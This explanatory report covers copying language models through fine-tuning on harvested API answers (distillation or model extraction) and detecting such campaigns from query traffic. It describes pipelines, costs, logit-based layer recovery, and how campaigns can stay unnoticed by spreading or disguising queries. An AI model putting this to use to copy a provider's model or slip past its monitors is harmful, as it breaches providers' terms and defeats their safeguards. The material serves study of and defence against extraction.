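# Copying a Language Model by Fine-Tuning on Its Answers, and Detecting It from Query Traffic

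## What it means to copy a model through its answers

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which the developer sets by training the program on very large collections of writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and give customers access through an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends a prompt over the internet, and the company's servers run the model and return its response. A prompt and its response are together called an exchange.

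Anyone who saves enough exchanges with a language model can use them to train a different model. The model that wrote the responses is called the teacher, the model being trained is the student, and training a student on a teacher's outputs is called distillation. In the simplest version, the copier stores each exchange as a harvested pair, a training example with the prompt as input and the response as target. The copier then uses these pairs for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts an existing model's weights to make it more likely to produce the target responses. The student is usually already a competent language model, and the pairs move its answers closer to the teacher's. Security researchers call this procedure "model extraction", and they call the teacher the "victim" and the student the "surrogate".

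### What an API gives away

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one. A text-only API gives the customer just the picked tokens. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) assumes this level of access in its comparison of copying methods. The copier may know what the model is for and which family it belongs to, but has no access to its weights, internal states, token probabilities or training data.

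Weights normally stay hidden, with one well-known exception. Some APIs used to return the probabilities of the most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that this was enough to recover a model's last layer. That layer turns an internal list of *h* numbers into one score for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary, and *h* (a few thousand) is far smaller than *l* (tens of thousands or more). The lists of scores therefore all lie in a space of only *h* dimensions, so once someone has gathered more than *h* of them, every further list is a linear combination of earlier ones. The point at which this happens reveals *h*, and more algebra on the same lists recovers the layer itself, up to a linear transformation. The researchers extracted the whole layer from two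 small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the attack harder. Even at its best, the attack recovered only a small part of the model, and it has little to do with what someone can learn from plain text.

### Weights, behaviour and skill

"Copying a model" can mean several things, and claims about copying often shift between these meanings. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sorts them by difficulty.

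The most ambitious aim is to copy the model's weights exactly. This is impossible from inputs and outputs alone for many kinds of network, because different weights can produce identical behaviour. In a ReLU network, a common type, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged.

A copier might settle for a model that gives the same output as the teacher on every possible input, whatever its weights. Jagielski and colleagues call this functional equivalence, and they proved that it can take an impractical number of queries to achieve. They constructed small networks of width 3*k*, taking inputs with *p* possible values each, that need on the order of *p*^*k* queries to copy. With the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary digital image and *k* = 10, that comes to about 10^24 queries. These networks are deliberate worst cases,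 so they don't establish how hard any particular commercial model is to copy. Fidelity is a weaker aim, which requires only that student and teacher agree on inputs of some chosen kind.

Skill at a task is the easiest goal to reach. The student is judged against the correct answer rather than the teacher's, so it doesn't need to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, as a faithful copy would. Harvested prompt-answer pairs are used to gain this kind of skill. A company that wants its own model to write better code has no particular reason to care whether that model also shares the teacher's errors about medieval history.

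A student model can learn a teacher's skills without learning to write like it. Liu and colleagues used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as teacher and one with 8 billion as student, and gave each copying method 1,000 queries. Plain fine-tuning on the full responses produced a student with an average accuracy of 61.10% on six tests and a score of 0.337 for how closely its free-form text matched the teacher's (1 is a perfect match, and unrelated texts score around 0). A method that strips each response down to the bare answer before training reached almost the same accuracy, 61.05%, but a resemblance score of only 0.073. A difference in style is therefore not enough to rule out that a rival's model is a copy.

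### From compression to extraction

The term distillation entered machine learning with *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google, who credited Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier form of the idea. A large model, or a committee of models, gave good answers but took too much computation to run for every user. The researchers wanted a small model that did nearly as well, and were not trying to steal anyone's model.

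Ordinary training would show the small model a picture and its correct label. Hinton and colleagues had it match the large model's whole set of probabilities instead. A classifier that is nearly certain it has a picture of a BMW still gives "garbage truck" a much higher probability than "carrot", and those ratios carry information about how the classifier generalises. Since the small probabilities sit so close to zero that they hardly affect training, the researchers evened them out with a "temperature" *T*:

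$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the model's raw score for class *i* and $q_i$ is the resulting probability. At *T* = 1 this is the usual formula, and a higher *T* gives unlikely classes more weight. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 after it also learned to match a larger network's softened probabilities. The larger network made 67. In another experiment, the small network trained on data with every 3 removed. After an adjustment to the one number that controlled how readily it answered "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

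All this required a teacher whose probabilities the trainers could read. Researchers now call this white-box distillation. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts it with black-box distillation, in which the student gets only the teacher's text.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, turned to teachers that belong to somebody else. Amazon and a smaller company, BigML, were selling access to simple prediction models, and their services returned a confidence value with each prediction. For one popular type, logistic regression, that value gives the game away. The model predicts yes or no from *d* measurements *x*, with confidence $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)})$, which rearranges to

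$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta.$$

Each query gives a linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns (the *d* weights *w* and the constant *β*), so *d* + 1 random queries will almost always determine the model. The researchers attacked models they had set up in their own accounts on the two services. Using between 650 and 4,013 queries, they obtained copies that agreed with the original on every input they tried. When they used predictions without confidence values, some attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries.

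Language models are far too large for anyone to solve for their weights this way, so extraction research on them turned to fine-tuning. An early demonstration was *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs* (Krishna, Tomar and colleagues, 2019). BERT is a language model that Google had released publicly, and many developers fine-tuned it for narrow tasks such as telling favourable film reviews from hostile ones. Krishna and colleagues built such services themselves, queried them, and fine-tuned a fresh public BERT on the answers. On film reviews, the copy was right 91.4% of the time against the original's 93.1%, after 67,349 queries that would have cost about $62. Their most expensive attack cost roughly $500. The copy fell further short on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where it scored 77.8% against the original's 85.8%.

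In that work, hiding the probabilities barely helped the defender. When the original returned only labels, the copy's accuracy on film reviews fell from 91.4% to 91.3%. The copies also learned the task without becoming equivalent to the original. On a reading-comprehension test, the copy scored 86.1 and the original 90.6, but on scrambled questions like those the copy had trained on, its answers scored only 59.2 for overlap with the original's, on the same 100-point scale.

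Each of these copies could do only one job. Modern chat models answer almost any prompt in prose, so a copier can choose which skill to copy by choosing the prompts, as projects like Self-Instruct and Alpaca soon showed.

### Why plain pairs are the baseline

Fine-tuning on harvested pairs requires only the ordinary answers that the teacher gives every paying customer. It also performs well against more complicated methods. Of the six that Liu and colleagues compared, the best reached 61.12% average accuracy, 0.02 percentage points above plain fine-tuning, and two with more elaborate training did worse, at 57.41% and 55.80%. The comparison used one teacher, one student and one modest budget. The student had also been instruction-trained before it was fine-tuned on any harvested pairs, so the percentages rank the methods but do not measure how much the pairs added. Still, anyone who proposes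 a more complicated way of copying, or a defence against one, has to show that it beats this simple procedure.

In accounts of real copying, a teacher has two other uses. The first is to supply reasoning traces, the working that a model writes before its final answer, which show a student the steps as well as the result. Providers often hide or summarise these traces, so an ordinary harvested pair of prompt and answer may include little of the working behind the answer.

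The other use of the teacher is to score the student's own attempts. The scores serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. This helps most where success is hard to check. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank, gives the example of translating a whole codebase into another programming language without losing a feature.

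### Permitted and illicit distillation

None of these uses is improper in itself. According to CNAS, OpenAI sells tools that let business customers distil its models, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3. In July 2026, the White House accused the Chinese company Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model, while White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios praised "legitimate" distillation as vital to open AI development, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

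The industry distinguishes kinds of distillation by whether the model's owner permits them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from a body that represents the large AI developers, counts distillation as authorised when it happens inside one company or under an open model's permissive licence. It describes adversarial distillation as often involving covert or indirect access to a model's outputs and often breaking the developer's terms of use. In this report, "illicit distillation" means distillation without the permission of the teacher's owner, which usually breaches those terms. CNAS defines "adversarial distillation" more narrowly, as copying at scale for the benefit of a foreign adversary.

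Whether illicit distillation is theft is disputed. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that it is not, because the weights never leave the company's servers and the copier receives the kind of output that any account holder could get. On this view, a breach of terms is a fairly ordinary wrong, and the serious misconduct is using false identities and getting around a provider's access controls. Sokhansanj also cites Elon Musk's court testimony that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another. CNAS replies in effect that the distinction offers little reassurance, since companies have spent heavily on guarding their weights and distillation extracts much of the value without taking them. Both can be right, since the first is a legal point about what the copier took and the second is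 a strategic point about what the copier can do afterwards.

The text of a single exchange can't be used to tell whether copying is permitted, because a licensed customer and an impostor can send the same prompt and train on the same reply. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method on its list has benign uses. Evidence of illicit copying has to come from other sources, such as who holds the accounts, or from patterns across many exchanges.

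### The terms of detection

Patterns matter because large-scale copying is usually a campaign, a coordinated effort spread over many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), for instance, describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts in a campaign are called colluding accounts. A query monitor looks for them by examining only queries, without payment records, network addresses or device data.

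A monitor can compare millions of prompts by converting each one into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers that represents the text as a point in space. A separate model places texts with similar meanings close together. "How do I sort a list in Python?" lands near "Python code to put an array in order", though they share few words, and far from a question about bread. If a thousand accounts keep asking for worked algebra problems, their prompts form a dense cluster of points, even if no two are identical.

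A monitor's detection rate is the share of campaigns that set off an alarm, and its false-alarm rate is the share of campaign-free cases that do. Judging a monitor requires both rates, since one that always sounds the alarm detects every campaign. The number of false alarms also depends on what counts as a case. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, judges traffic a week at a time and aims for false alarms in at most 1% of weeks without a campaign, or about one every two years. If the same 1% applied to individual accounts, a provider with a million honest customers would wrongly flag 10,000 of them at every check.

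## How prompts and answers become training data

A query monitor can analyze only prompts, and the way people produce training data determines what those prompts look like. Fine-tuning takes thousands of prompts paired with collected answers, and most people don't want to write that many prompts by hand. They usually write a few example tasks, have a language model produce variations, discard the repetitive ones, collect and filter answers, and fine-tune the student model on what remains.

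Two academic projects established the method. *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 on training examples that GPT-3 had written itself, so teacher and student were the same model. GPT-3 was an OpenAI model that could continue a text but mostly failed to follow instructions. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used two different models. It fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on answers from text-davinci-003, a newer OpenAI model that already followed instructions well. OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models, which was one reason its Stanford developers restricted Alpaca to academic research.

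| | Self-Instruct (Wang and colleagues) | Alpaca (Taori and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Seed tasks | 175 | The same 175 |
| Similarity limit for new instructions | 0.7 (ROUGE-L) | 0.7 (ROUGE-L) |
| Training data | 52,445 instructions, 82,439 worked examples | 52,000 instructions, one example each |
| Teacher | GPT-3 ("davinci") | text-davinci-003 |
| Student | GPT-3 ("davinci") | LLaMA 7B |
| Cost of generating data | About $600 | Under $500 |
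| Cost of fine-tuning | $338 | Under $100 |

### Choosing skills and writing seeds

The seed tasks influence the rest of the training data. Wang and colleagues wanted general ability, so they and their labmates wrote 175 varied tasks, each with one worked example. Twenty-five asked the model to choose from a short list of labels, such as whether a review is positive or negative, and the other 150 were open-ended. The researchers noted that coding seeds make a model more likely to generate coding tasks, so someone who wanted to improve only a model's coding could use only coding seeds.

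The copier writes the seeds on their own computer, so this step does not appear in the provider's logs. But the seeds determine the topics of the later prompts, which the logs will contain. Thousands of prompts generated from coding seeds have embeddings that lie close together, while the embeddings of prompts generated from 175 varied tasks spread out. This difference affects detection, and Khilar's monitor caught campaigns of generated maths problems in most test weeks but almost never caught campaigns of Alpaca prompts.

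### Generating variations

Each Self-Instruct request gave GPT-3 a numbered list of eight instructions under the heading "Come up with a series of tasks" and left the ninth line blank for GPT-3 to continue the list. Six of the eight examples came from seed tasks written by people and two from GPT-3's own earlier output, so the collection gradually moved away from those seed tasks.

GPT-3 then turned each new instruction into a worked example. For most tasks, it wrote an input and then an output. This order produced lopsided data for tasks with fixed labels. For example, when the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote correct sentences. The researchers therefore had it first classify every instruction by whether the task had fixed labels, using a prompt with 31 instructions already classified. For tasks with fixed labels, GPT-3 wrote the label first and then an input to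 match.

Alpaca dropped most of these steps. Its published code, Stanford Alpaca, put a fixed set of written requirements and three random seed tasks into each request. The model replied with a list of new tasks, including their inputs and answers. According to the Stanford Alpaca documentation, each request produced about 20 tasks, which cut the cost considerably. At that rate, 52,000 pairs take about 2,600 requests, plus more to replace tasks that the filters rejected. Estimating the size of a harvested dataset from the number of requests therefore requires knowing how many answers each response contains.

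Generation leaves a clearer shared template than any other step. Every request repeats the same long opening with a different handful of examples, and asks for something few ordinary customers want. But the template does not identify the sender, because unrelated groups can send nearly identical requests after copying the prompt from the same public repository. *REFINE-AF* (2025), a later research project on instruction data, reused Alpaca's prompt to generate 15,000 instructions of its own.

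### Removing near-duplicates

A language model that generates thousands of tasks soon starts to repeat itself. Both projects compared every new instruction with all the earlier ones using ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping wording. If two texts have *m* and *n* words, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order (gaps allowed) has *L* words, their similarity is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}.$$

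"Write a short poem about the sea" and "Write a short story about the sea" each have seven words, and six of them match in order, so the score is 12/14, or 0.86, and the second instruction is discarded. "Compose a few lines of verse on the ocean" has nine words and shares only "a" and "the" with the first instruction. It scores 4/16, or 0.25, and is kept, although it asks for nearly the same thing.

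This limits what duplicate removal can hide from a provider. The filter reduces repeated wording but leaves repeated meaning, which embeddings can still detect. The filter also runs after the tasks are generated, so if the teacher wrote them, as in Alpaca, its provider has already logged the rejected ones. If another model wrote them, the teacher's provider receives only the filtered list.

Other filters remove tasks that the student could not use. The Alpaca code drops instructions with fewer than four words or more than 150, and any that mention images, video or music. It also drops instructions that begin "Write a program", because the teacher kept adding those words to tasks where it was unclear whether the answer should be a program or a result.

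### Collecting answers

Collecting answers is simplest when the prompts already exist. In *DistillGuard*, a test of defences against distillation, Jiang (2026) had an open model with 14 billion parameters answer 10,000 prompts once each: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang then trained a student model half that size on the answers. This method is visible in query traffic as a high volume of requests, because each prompt-answer pair requires one.

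A few months before Alpaca, Wang and colleagues tried a similar method at the end of their study. They kept their generated instructions and inputs but replaced GPT-3's outputs with those of a stronger OpenAI model, which they described as distillation. The resulting student model performed better.

Raw answers need some cleaning before training. Models often add an introductory line even when the prompt forbids it, and *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares human-written and generated training data, removes these lines by pattern matching. It also discards answers much longer or shorter than human ones, which reduced the average length of general-help answers from 227 tokens to 180. This cleaning doesn't involve the teacher, so it doesn't appear in the provider's logs.

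### The pipeline in 2025 and 2026

Recent open projects follow the same steps but choose among the options by experiment. Two of the best documented took their answers from teacher models with openly available weights. Anyone can run such a teacher on their own hardware, and then no outside provider has logs to inspect. The projects still show what requests an effective pipeline generates.

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, ran more than 1,000 experiments on training data for mathematical, programming and scientific reasoning. For each option, they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter student on 31,600 examples and compared the average test scores. They began with 62 sources of questions, some human-written and some generated. Mixing in more sources made the student worse. It averaged 41.3 with the two best programming sources and 36.4 with the 16 best. A copier who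 wants strong results therefore has a reason to concentrate on a few kinds of question. The experiments covered only reasoning skills, so a student meant for general conversation might need more variety.

The researchers then chose questions within each source. For programming, a small OpenAI model rated the difficulty of each question, and the researchers kept the hardest. For maths and science, another small OpenAI model answered every question, and the researchers kept the questions with the longest answers. This kind of selection can create more traffic than collecting the training answers. About 3 million maths questions went into the filter, and the final dataset has 850,000 maths examples, made up of about 53,000 different questions with 16 answers each.

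Collecting sixteen answers to each question also means sending the same prompt sixteen times, which is an obvious pattern in any log. The teacher was QwQ-32B, an open model from the Qwen team. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on several tests, but QwQ-32B produced better students, so the most capable model is not always the best one to copy.

In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, Pi, Lam and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) wanted to teach models to work in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. Their teacher model, DeepSeek-V3.2, first wrote the tasks. Each request named one of nine domains, such as security or data science, and asked for a new task that combined three to five skills from that domain, along with automatic tests for the solution. The teacher then attempted the tasks, which gave 139,841 training examples. It also wrote tasks by adapting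 existing problems, which gave another 124,366. The researchers made 226,313 more by adding a standard instruction to each of a set of existing maths, programming and bug-fixing prompts.

Each of these examples is a whole working session, in which the teacher issues a few commands, receives the terminal's output, and issues more, so a single example can take many requests. The domain instructions are almost word for word the same except for a list of topics, and this shared template is strong evidence that someone is mass-producing tasks. Later, every request in a working session opens with the long instructions of Terminus 2, a public program that connects a model to a terminal. This is much weaker evidence, because every developer who uses Terminus 2 sends the same instructions.

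There is little evidence that removing wrong answers from the training data helps. When Wang and colleagues checked 200 of their own examples, only 58% had a correct and acceptable output. Guha and colleagues compared maths datasets of equal size and got an average score of 40.0 from answers that a GPT model had verified, against 41.6 from a random selection. Jiang replaced 30% of the teacher's answers with deliberately wrong ones, and the student's maths score fell only from 67.8% to 66.6%. Pi and colleagues saw the largest effect, with the student doing better when failed attempts were kept. A student trained on every attempt solved 12.4% of test tasks, and one trained only on successful attempts solved 5.1%. The second student had less than a third as many examples, so some of that gap must come from quantity. Still, a provider can't expect a copier to send a second round of requests to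 check the answers.

Builders also update old datasets. The Allen Institute for AI did this for its open model, *Olmo 3* (2025), replacing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in existing examples with answers from GPT-4.1. It also added prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots. Ordinary people wrote these prompts, so it is hard to tell from their content whether the sender is collecting training data. A provider could compare incoming requests with public collections, but a match would show only that someone is using the collection, perhaps to test a model.

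### What fine-tuning optimises

Let $x_i$ be the prompt in harvested pair *i*, and let $y_{i,1}, \dots, y_{i,T_i}$ be the tokens of the teacher's response. A student with weights $\theta$ assigns each token a probability $q_\theta$, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of the response. The SFT loss over *N* pairs is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log q_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,<t}).$$

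A token that the student gave probability 1 adds nothing to the loss. With natural logarithms, a token at 0.5 adds 0.69 and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6. Training changes the weights to lower the total, which makes the teacher's words more probable.

The training loss counts only the response tokens, so the student is trained to answer prompts but not to write them. Wang and colleagues gave prompt tokens a weight of zero because that worked better. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of how early training shapes a model's persona, likewise counts only the assistant's tokens.

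A short derivation shows why lowering this loss pulls the student towards the teacher. Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the teacher gives the whole response *y* to prompt *x*. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the inner sum above is simply $\log q_\theta(y\mid x)$. If the copier samples responses from the teacher, the expected loss on one prompt is

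$$-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log q_\theta(y\mid x) = \underbrace{-\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log p(y\mid x)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_y p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q_\theta(y\mid x)}}_{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)}.$$

The entropy measures how unpredictable the teacher's answers are, and nothing in the student can change it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, the extra loss that comes from the student's probabilities being different. It is never negative. Since $\log u \le u - 1$ for every positive *u*, with equality only at *u* = 1,

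$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta) = \sum_y p\log\frac{q_\theta}{p} \le \sum_y (q_\theta - p) \le 0.$$

The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the expected loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher exactly. A real student only approximates the teacher because its capacity and data are limited.

The proof assumes that the copier samples answers from the teacher's own distribution and keeps all of them. Jiang had the teacher pick its most probable token at every step, so a student trained on those answers doesn't learn how much the teacher's answers vary. If the copier filters out answers that fail a test, the student learns to imitate only the teacher's successful answers and doesn't learn how often the teacher fails.

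The expected loss is also limited to text that the teacher would write. When the student makes a mistake halfway through an answer, the pairs may contain no similar mistake and no example of how to recover from it. Pi and colleagues suggest that the teacher's failed attempts were useful because they contain errors and recoveries.

The teacher's provider normally can't see the fine-tuning, because the copier runs it on other machines. Self-Instruct was an exception because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned through OpenAI's own service, which gave OpenAI the entire training file. The training examples can also be worded differently from the requests. The Stanford Alpaca scripts, for example, added a standard introduction ("Below is an instruction that describes a task") to each pair only for fine-tuning, after the teacher had answered.

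### What one sampled answer leaves out

A small example shows what the copier loses by seeing text without probabilities. Suppose a prompt asks whether a tomato is a fruit or a vegetable, and the answer is one of three tokens. The teacher gives "fruit" a probability of 0.7, "vegetable" 0.2 and "both" 0.1. The student starts at 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Its expected loss is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.5 + 0.2\ln 0.25 + 0.1\ln 0.25) = 0.901.$$

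The teacher's entropy accounts for 0.802 of this, and the KL divergence for the remaining 0.099. Even a perfect copy would have an average loss of 0.802. Overconfidence also raises the loss. A student that put 0.98 on "fruit" and 0.01 on each of the others would have an expected loss of 1.396, because its loss is high whenever the teacher answers something else.

The copier never sees the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and stores only one word. Training then raises the student's raw score for that word by 1 minus the word's current probability, and lowers each other word's score by that other word's own current probability.

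| Stored answer | How often | Push on "fruit" | Push on "vegetable" | Push on "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fruit" | 70% | +0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| "vegetable" | 20% | −0.50 | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| "both" | 10% | −0.50 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| Weighted average | | +0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |

With the teacher's full probabilities, the student would get the bottom row from a single query. With one sampled answer, it gets one of the rows above, and 30% of the time that row pushes "fruit" down when it should go up. Repeating the query helps, but slowly. Sixteen samples estimate the teacher's 70% with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and have a 19% chance of never including "both". Reducing the standard error to one point takes 2,100 samples.

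In practice the loss is smaller than these figures suggest. The student uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so errors from different training pairs tend to cancel out, and a long response supplies hundreds of sampled tokens. Guha and colleagues tested the trade-off between more answers per question and more questions, using science datasets of equal size. Sixteen answers per question gave an average score of 36.2 and one answer per question gave 35.0, a difference not much larger than the measurement error. Similarly, Krishna and colleagues had earlier found that hiding a classifier's probabilities barely weakened the copy. Withholding probabilities makes copying less efficient but does not prevent it.

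### What 100,000 exchanges cost

Consider 100,000 exchanges with an average of 200 tokens in the prompt and 400 in the response. These are realistic lengths for ordinary instruction data. The filtered answers in *Human or Synthetic?* average 180 tokens for general help and 402 for summaries, and the general instruction sets in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* work out at between 509 and 657 tokens per example, prompt included. The total is 20 million prompt tokens and 40 million response tokens. If the provider charges $P_{\text{in}}$ dollars per million prompt tokens and $P_{\text{out}}$ per million response tokens, the bill is

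$$20\,P_{\text{in}} + 40\,P_{\text{out}}.$$

Prices differ widely between models and change often, so an estimate for a real case should use the teacher's list price. At an assumed $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the exchanges cost $60 + $600 = $660. Wang and colleagues recorded OpenAI's price in December 2022 as $0.02 per thousand tokens, which would make the same 60 million tokens cost $1,200. Jiang puts the cost of a few thousand queries in 2026 at tens of dollars, which is roughly a cent each, or about $1,000 for 100,000.

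At the same assumed prices, collecting one 4,000-token answer with detailed working for each of the 100,000 prompts would cost $6,060. Collecting sixteen short answers per prompt would cost $10,560.

Generating the prompts adds to the cost. Wang and colleagues spent $600 on about 30 million tokens. That is about 360 tokens for each worked example they kept, although the instruction, input and output of a typical example total fewer than 50 words. Most of the money went on the examples repeated in every request and on material that the filters discarded. Fine-tuning a small student model can cost less than the data. Fine-tuning Alpaca took three hours on eight data-centre processors.

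At these prices, cost alone would not deter a company. The request rate need not look unusual either. Spread over 30 days, 100,000 exchanges come to about 3,300 a day, or just over two a minute. One business customer with a busy support chatbot could easily send that many.

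## How much a copier gains from a given number of exchanges

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the students nearly matched their teacher. The developers of Vicuna, one such student, rated it at 90% of ChatGPT's quality. If these reports were right, a provider would have to worry about fairly modest traffic, since Alpaca had used only 52,000 prompt-answer pairs. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested such students more carefully and found them much weaker than reported.

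### Style comes more easily than ability

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on datasets of 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 conversations posted on the website ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. The researchers sent OpenAI no queries for this dataset, so a query monitor would have had no traffic from them to detect.

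About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But training on the broad data did not improve scores on tests with right and wrong answers, which covered exam questions, programming and facts from Wikipedia. Those scores rose with a larger base model but not with more of the broad data.

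The researchers also built a narrow dataset for the Wikipedia test, Natural Questions, by giving ChatGPT ten example questions with answers and having it write 6,000 more like them. Fine-tuning on it worked far better than fine-tuning on the much larger broad dataset. ChatGPT itself scored 31 on the test.

| Student | Before fine-tuning | After broad data | After 6,000 narrow pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
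| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

With 6,000 narrow pairs, the larger student closed 7 points of an 11-point gap. With the broad data, it lost 5 points.

The crowd workers had mostly responded to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13% of the time, and the student with the most training data did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt was also a list 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. People who didn't check the facts took confident, well-organised answers for correct ones. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that a modest amount of fine-tuning mainly trains it to use that knowledge.

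Later results suggest that "false promise" is too strong, at least for reasoning. Base models are much better than LLaMA was, so fine-tuning has more ability to bring out, and some teachers also write out long reasoning traces. The 2023 experiments had neither advantage. The researchers also didn't try reinforcement learning with the teacher as judge, which they said might improve results.

### Skills the student has and skills it lacks

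Khilar measured how the gain grows with the number of pairs and found two different patterns. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, which already solved about a third of the problems, improved by 9.8 percentage points after training on 100 pairs. Training on 900 pairs gave no further improvement. The model already had the skill, and the pairs only taught it how to present its answers. Khilar calls this the elicitation regime.

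SmolLM2-360M, an even smaller model, started at just 3.5%, so it had to learn the mathematics itself. In this extraction regime, it kept improving up to 10,000 pairs, the largest number Khilar tried.

| Student and test | Pairs | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 100 | 9.8 |
| | 300 | 7.5 |
| | 900 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 (harder problems) | 1,000 | 12.0 |
| | 4,000 | 11.6 |
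| SmolLM2-360M, GSM8K | 1,000 | 7.5 |
| | 3,000 | 10.4 |
| | 10,000 | 15.9 |

The gain per pair shrank as SmolLM2 trained on more pairs. It gained 7.5 points from its first 1,000 pairs, about 1.5 points per thousand from the next 2,000, and 0.8 per thousand from the last 7,000. The smaller gains would hardly discourage a copier, because the last 7,000 pairs would cost only about $46 at $660 per 100,000 exchanges. Even after 10,000 pairs, SmolLM2 solved only 19.4% of the problems.

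Only pairs about the skill itself helped the student learn it. When ordinary chat made up half of the training set, SmolLM2 learned about as much as it would have from the mathematics half alone. This is one reason disguising the queries reduces the gain for a copier whose student lacks the skill, and in Khilar's tests the campaigns that escaped every detector kept at most 42% of it. In the elicitation regime, disguise did not measurably reduce the gain.

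The extraction curve comes from one small student, one benchmark and two training runs at each size. SmolLM2 solved 14 of the 400 test problems before training and 30 more after training on 1,000 pairs. The answers came from a published dataset rather than a live teacher. The curve is good evidence that the two regimes exist, but a provider can't use it to estimate how many exchanges a large company would need to copy a frontier model's programming skill.

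The content of exchanges can matter far more than their number. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) used live commercial models as teachers and raised Llama-3.2-3B from 0.76% to between 52% and 55% on GSM8K by training it on the teachers' reasoning as well as their answers. Training on questions and answers alone raised it to only 3.4%. A student trained on the reasoning can work through a problem in steps instead of having to produce the result at once. Some of the gain may still reflect ability the student already had, since a score below 1% can mean that a model fails to answer in the expected form.

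Student models in the same research gained even from summaries of the reasoning, and Allouah and colleagues warn against assuming that summarising removes the risk.

### What a thousand good examples can do

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on exactly 1,000 examples. People wrote nearly all of the answers, many of them on advice websites, so LIMA was not a copy of another model. It still shows how few examples a strong base model needs to become a usable assistant. On 300 prompts, human judges tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 pairs. In 43% of cases, they rated LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's.

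In a separate experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers increased the training set up to 16-fold with data of the same kind, but the model's helpfulness ratings did not improve. Filtering the answers for quality raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale, and varied questions worked better than uniform ones. However, these ratings measure how good an answer seems, and Gudibande and colleagues had found that such ratings can rise while factual accuracy stays flat or falls.

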